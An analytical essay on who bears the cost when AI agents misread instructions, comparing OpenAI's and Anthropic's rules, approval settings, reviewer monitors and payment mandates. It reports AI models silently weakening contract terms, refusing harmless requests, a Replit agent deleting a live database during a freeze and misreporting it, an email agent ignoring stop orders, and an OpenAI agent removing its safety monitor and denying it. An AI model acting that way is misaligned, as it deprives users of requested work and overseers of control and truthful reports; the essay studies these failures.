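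| As the means by which its supplier acts as the user's agent | The user | The supplier |
| As a product | Usually the user | The maker, if a design defect causes injury or property damage; otherwise usually the user |

If the software itself were liable, injured users and sellers would get no compensation unless the law also required insurance or a fund. Treating the software as a product helps with physical harm, but most misread instructions cause purely financial loss, which, as with phantom braking, product liability law seldom covers.

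Treating an AI agent as the user's tool is simple, protects sellers who cannot see the user's instructions, and gives users a reason to set spending limits. But users can do little about how well the agent interprets language. Suppose it unreasonably misreads one booking request in 1,000, and each error costs the user $110 on average. Someone who makes ten bookings a year loses an average of about $1.10 a year and has no reason to sue or switch. Across ten million bookings, users lose $1.1 million, and the supplier could probably prevent much of that for less.

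The best rule is probably to hold users to the contracts their AI agents make with sellers, except where the seller should have noticed the mistake, and to let users recover their losses from the agent's supplier if the agent's reading of their instructions was unreasonable. Agency law reaches the same result with a human travel agent, and this rule would do so without treating the software as a person. British consumer law already comes close for paid services, since a supplier must use reasonable care and skill and cannot contract out of that duty to consumers. But the user would still have to prove that the misreading was unreasonable, which will often depend on a record of what the user said, what other information the agent had and whether it had a chance to ask. The supplier usually holds that record.

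## What AI agents do with unclear or risky instructions

Agency law can settle afterwards who pays for a misread instruction, but the supplier mostly determines what an AI agent does at the time. The supplier trains the underlying model on certain rules and decides when the product must stop for approval. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules and instruct their models to consider what users mean, not just their literal words, without overruling them. Tests and accidents in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the models often fail to do this.

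### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its GPT models, which power ChatGPT, to behave. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that every rule in it has one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override the top level in a conversation. OpenAI alone controls the second, companies that build products on its models can change the third, and users can switch off the fourth by asking. The lowest level holds guidelines that context can override. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, gave the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly permits swearing. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

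Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new version's main passage on interpretation. According to that passage, a model that reads instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its user did not foresee, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. If a user wants to send an angry email, GPT may point out that they could regret it, but it must not treat its guess about that regret as the user's decision not to send it.

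In another of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait before deciding, because ordering the cake at once would ignore the earlier request and refusing would take that request too far. This limit is softer than the 24-hour wait on British gambling sites, because a user who wants the cake only has to say so.

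Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The lava cake example is fairly easy because the user had stated the wish. It would be harder if GPT had only noticed a month of salads. The Spec tells GPT to distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them, which suggests that GPT should be more hesitant to mention the salads than a stated wish.

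The rule on side effects may be the most important one for an agent. If a task would cost the user much more than the request naturally implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms allow, GPT needs explicit permission for that effect. This rule was at the top level until October but is now at the user level, so a user can waive it. GPT also must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

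The 2025 version had a more troubling rule: the model would normally ignore an instruction it suspected was a mistake. Taken literally, that would let an agent behave like autocorrect. The new version discusses the problem at greater length and tells GPT to check when it expects the user might not endorse the request on reflection.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. The company has been testing how well they follow it since at least March, when Guo and Wolfe (2026) described a set of tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

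### Anthropic's rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. Anthropic also uses the document in Claude's training. It tells Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. Amanda Askell, its lead author, told Axios that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic" (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

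On most everyday requests the two companies want nearly the same behaviour.

| Situation | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is unclear | Cover the likely readings if possible, or ask | Look for the underlying goal and unstated standards |
| The user's plan seems unwise | Warn, then leave the decision to the user | Voice the concern, then respect the decision |
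| The plan is legal and endangers only the user | Help the user reflect, without deciding for them | Weigh welfare against autonomy, and generally favour autonomy |
| The agent is about to do something destructive | Get permission for effects the request does not imply | Consider pausing, since a check is most valuable just before the act |
| The task is long and the user is away | Fill in details, but control the side effects | Find a way to ask, or make reversible choices and keep working |

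OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on refusal. OpenAI has its model obey unless a higher-ranking rule forbids it. Anthropic lets Claude decline a task that Claude judges sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector would. Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies on Claude's judgement. It concedes that firm rules can be more predictable, transparent and testable, but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

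A person who hires a human assistant faces the same choice, and many would prefer the one with good judgement. But an employer can get to know an assistant over months, whereas users may get a new version of a model several times a year, so predictability matters more in a product. Users also need to know when the model has declined something, and Anthropic strictly requires Claude to be open about this. Claude may help with part of a task or suggest a safer route, but it should not present a watered-down result as the real one.

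### Changing the work without telling the user

Claude seems to break that rule often. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful work orders from businesses, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated or writing a personnel policy. A model passed if it wrote what the order asked for or kept its suggested changes clearly separate, and failed if it weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

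| Model | Work orders silently altered |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 of 145 (42.8%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 of 145 (29.7%) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models not made by Anthropic, combined | 109 of 1,885 (5.8%) |

The two Claude models failed most often in legal work, where they altered 70.8% of the orders, compared with 19.9% for the other models. In one group of personnel tasks, the Claude models altered 66.7% and the others 5.1%.

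A gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though each model attempted each order only once. The exact rates are less reliable because they depend on the mix of tasks and on what counts as weakening an instruction. A strict marker, for example, might fail a contract for one extra caveat. AlShikh is also a co-founder of Writer, which sells its own AI models to businesses.

Suppose a supplier has agreed to a 5% late fee, but the model drafting the contract writes 2% as a less harsh fee. The contract reads fluently and looks complete, and nothing marks the change. As when Excel converts gene names to dates, the error can go unnoticed until someone relies on it. A human agent who did this would have exceeded their authority, even if the lower fee was sensible.

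AlShikh then challenged the Claude models about 65 of the changes. In 75.4% of cases the model admitted substituting its own judgement, and in 20% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence of why the changes happened, because chatbots tend to agree with people who accuse them. They do suggest that a user who spots a change can usually get the model to acknowledge it, though changes are difficult to spot.

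### Objecting openly

Models can also object to an instruction but still follow it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 instructions to suppress their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 objected but complied on 17 items and refused on 8. GPT-5 objected but complied on 5 and refused on 16. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused once, and the other three models never resisted.

The two models that resisted did so about equally often, on 25 and 21 items, but users would experience them very differently. An objection that comes with the completed work takes a few seconds to read, while a refusal leaves the user without the work. The difference in objections was statistically significant, but the difference in refusals, 16 against 8, could be due to chance. Both models are also several versions old, so the result is better evidence of the range of possible behaviour than of how current products behave.

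Together with AlShikh's results, this suggests that a single obedience score would hide what users most need to know. Opus 4.7 was fairly willing to object openly, while its successor, Opus 5.5, often changed the work without saying so. The tasks differed too much to show that Claude itself changed between versions.

### Permission settings

Products also have controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. ChatGPT's agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, asks the user before making a purchase or taking certain other consequential actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can let some or all actions go ahead without approval.

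Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes how Anthropic examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's developer interface. An online summary, jc-aiwiki, gives figures for how people's habits changed with experience.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action goes ahead without asking | about 20% | over 40% |
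| How often users interrupt Claude | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users approved less in advance and interrupted more, which makes sense because someone who no longer approves every step has to step in when something goes wrong. But an interruption comes later than a refused approval, and may come too late to stop an action that takes effect at once. Supervising by interruption is therefore better suited to work that is easy to undo, such as editing code that has a saved earlier version, than to sending email.

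The longest runs of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. These were extreme cases, about one in a thousand, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concluded, in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that users give models less autonomy than the models could handle. That inference relies partly on the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, which doesn't measure how well it identifies what the user wants. A user might reasonably limit even a very capable agent's freedom to change late fees.

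Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users who get approval requests grant 93% of them. They may still be reading the requests, since most of an agent's actions are sound. But if an agent asks about everything, users may start to approve by habit, much as clinicians dismissed hospital alerts, and each question then becomes less useful.

Some suppliers have a second AI model review risky actions. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* says that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval when an action crosses a boundary. Anthropic introduced a similar reviewer for Claude Code in March 2026. In Anthropic's own tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

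If one action in 1,000 goes too far, every 100,000 actions would include 100 bad ones. That reviewer would block 83 of them, along with about 400 sound actions, so roughly five in six of its blocks would be wrong. The user would still face only about 480 interruptions, few enough that they might read each one, compared with 100,000 if they had to approve every action. The other 17 bad actions would go ahead with no human check.

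### Buying a coat with a payment mandate

Approval requests don't settle what happens when a customer later disputes a purchase. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 other organisations in September 2025. The protocol addresses such disputes with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user authorised that nobody can alter without detection.

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy a warm black coat for under $200 by Friday. If the customer is present to approve the purchase, the agent searches and the shop returns a signed offer listing the coat, price and terms. The customer checks and signs it on a phone, which creates a cart mandate. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part and whether the customer was present. If the customer later denies agreeing to buy that coat at that price, the shop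 can produce the signature.

A customer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance. It contains the request in ordinary words and can include conditions, such as which shops the agent may use, whether the purchase must be refundable and when the permission expires. When the agent finds a product that meets the conditions, it buys it. Only some of these conditions are easy for software to check.

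| Customer's condition | What the agent must still decide |
|---|---|
| Under $200 | Whether a $190 coat with $18 delivery qualifies |
| Refundable | Whether store credit counts as a refund |
| By Friday | Whether the coat must arrive by Friday or only be on order |
| Black | Whether a coat the shop calls "charcoal" is black |
| Warm | How warm, and for what climate |

The protocol proves what the customer signed, which is only part of what they meant. If an agent knows from the customer's calendar that they are moving to Norway, it should interpret "warm" differently, but the mandate doesn't have to record that the agent knew about the move. The signed cart shows that the customer accepted this coat, but not which cheaper coats the agent left out or whether a shop paid it to leave them out.

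A mandate would still help with evidence, because the agent's supplier would no longer hold the only record of what the user asked for. It would also give sellers some notice of the user's limits, which would ease the main difficulty with the European Law Institute's strictest draft definition of an unexpected outcome. The user could reduce the remaining uncertainty by writing "under $200 including delivery", but few people would think of every such detail before shopping. An agent could help by asking about delivery before the user signs.

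### Do agents ask when they should?

In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode* described this as the most surprising result. Claude offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and sought approval before acting in 11%. If the first two groups both count as questions about what the user wanted, they make up about half of the stops.

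These figures cannot show whether Claude asked at the right times, because they leave out the cases where it guessed but should have asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing details from the descriptions of real software problems in a standard benchmark. Some agents had to work from the vague version alone, while others could question a simulated user who had the full description.

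Agents that asked for clarification solved up to 74% more problems than those working from the vague description alone. But the agents were poor at recognising which descriptions were incomplete, and often did not ask unless the researchers encouraged them to.

Telling a vague instruction from a complete one is harder than it looks, because both can be equally short. "Fix the login bug" is clear if the program has only one. The simulated user also answered at once and never tired of questions, so the experiment measured the benefit of asking without most of the delay and annoyance it can cause. OpenAI's guidance reflects those drawbacks. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in unspecified details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

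The "clean up my desktop" example in the 2025 Model Spec shows how an agent can avoid both harmful guesses and needless questions. Deleting every file would misread the request, and an agent that asks about each file is hardly worth using. The agent can move the files into a dated folder and tell the user where they went without asking first, because the user can undo the move. As with the refundable flight, a reversible first step is often better than guessing or asking. This does not work for a payment to a stranger or an email to a customer, and the Model Spec calls for extra care with actions like these.

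### Needless refusals and what users prefer

Chatbots have long annoyed people by refusing harmless requests. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to kill a computer process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. These keyword-based refusals are the simplest kind of false alarm, and a model can avoid them by interpreting the whole sentence correctly.

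More recent systems can do much better, although harmful requests are so rare that false alarms can still outnumber correct refusals. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a filter designed mainly to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. The filter cut the success rate of automated attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to be statistically significant in the sample.

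If that increase is real, and one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get such help, the filter would stop about ten attempts in every million conversations and refuse 3,800 innocent ones. It would be worth having if preventing one success mattered more than avoiding about 400 needless refusals, which is clearly true for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The same filter would be absurd for a request for a rude limerick, and much of the public's irritation with refusals probably comes from safeguards that treat low-stakes requests like dangerous ones.

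People mind a refusal less when it comes with something useful. Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of requests and answers. Partial compliance, in which the chatbot gave general information but left out details a person could act on, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Users' motives had almost no effect on how they felt about the answers, so people with innocent reasons were not much more offended than others. The models tested rarely gave partial answers by default.

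Participants in that study judged conversations, but agents cannot always comply partially with a request. For example, an agent cannot carry out a general version of a request to delete a database. Where partial compliance is possible, as with AlShikh's contracts, it is acceptable only if the user knows about it. If a study measures satisfaction right after an answer, silent changes could even score well, because people do not resent changes they have not noticed.

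### When ChatGPT switched models

In September 2025 many ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI was sending some of their messages to a different model from the one they had selected. Early that month, shortly after the Raine family sued the company, OpenAI had announced that it would soon send sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before answering. When the switching began, users of GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked for its warmth, noticed the tone change in the middle of their chats.

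Paying ChatGPT users complained that they were getting a different model from the one they were paying for, and that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch between models was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

OpenAI had in effect altered the input without giving users an override. It had reasons for both choices, since a person in crisis may be the least likely to want a more cautious answer. But it could easily have put a notice beside each switched message, so that users didn't have to work out what had happened. The system was also bound to catch many people who were not in danger, because OpenAI was looking for a much wider range of emotional subjects than signs of suicidal planning.

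The episode is imperfect evidence of what most people think, because the protesters were unusually attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn that model in August, then restored it for paying customers after an earlier outcry. Users who had never chosen a model might not have noticed or minded the switch. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems, and he promised to relax them.

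### Deleted databases and inboxes

Other complaints have mostly come from people whose agents did too much. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him, incorrectly, that the deletion could not be reversed, and he recovered the data himself.

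Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating customers' development databases from those that run their live products, and worked on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan but not act. These changes addressed the real weakness, which was that Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation and the agent was technically able to ignore it.

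A similar weakness affected Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a home computer, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval before doing anything. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, so the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room and, by Yue's account, lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails and continued after Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer and stopped it.

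Both users had given clear instructions, so better interpretation would not have been enough. Yue's agent had lost its instruction when the conversation was condensed. A setting that required a click before each deletion would have survived because it would have been outside the conversation, as would an account that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them. Such controls resemble a seat-belt interlock more than a reminder to buckle up, except that they restrain the agent, which has no comfort to lose, rather than the user.

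Such accidents attract attention partly because they make good stories, and there is no public count of how many happen per million tasks. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its developer interface appeared irreversible, but that is still 8,000 per million. Agents also work fast enough to repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone checks.

A user who wants a hard stop needs a technical limit that the agent has no permission to change. In October 2026, Constantin reports, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI's new Spec, published a week later, forbids GPT to evade monitoring or conceal relevant information, and requires it to stop when someone with authority tells it to. These rules are at the top level, so users cannot waive them. But they work only if the model follows them, and an agent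 that removes its monitor is already breaking them.
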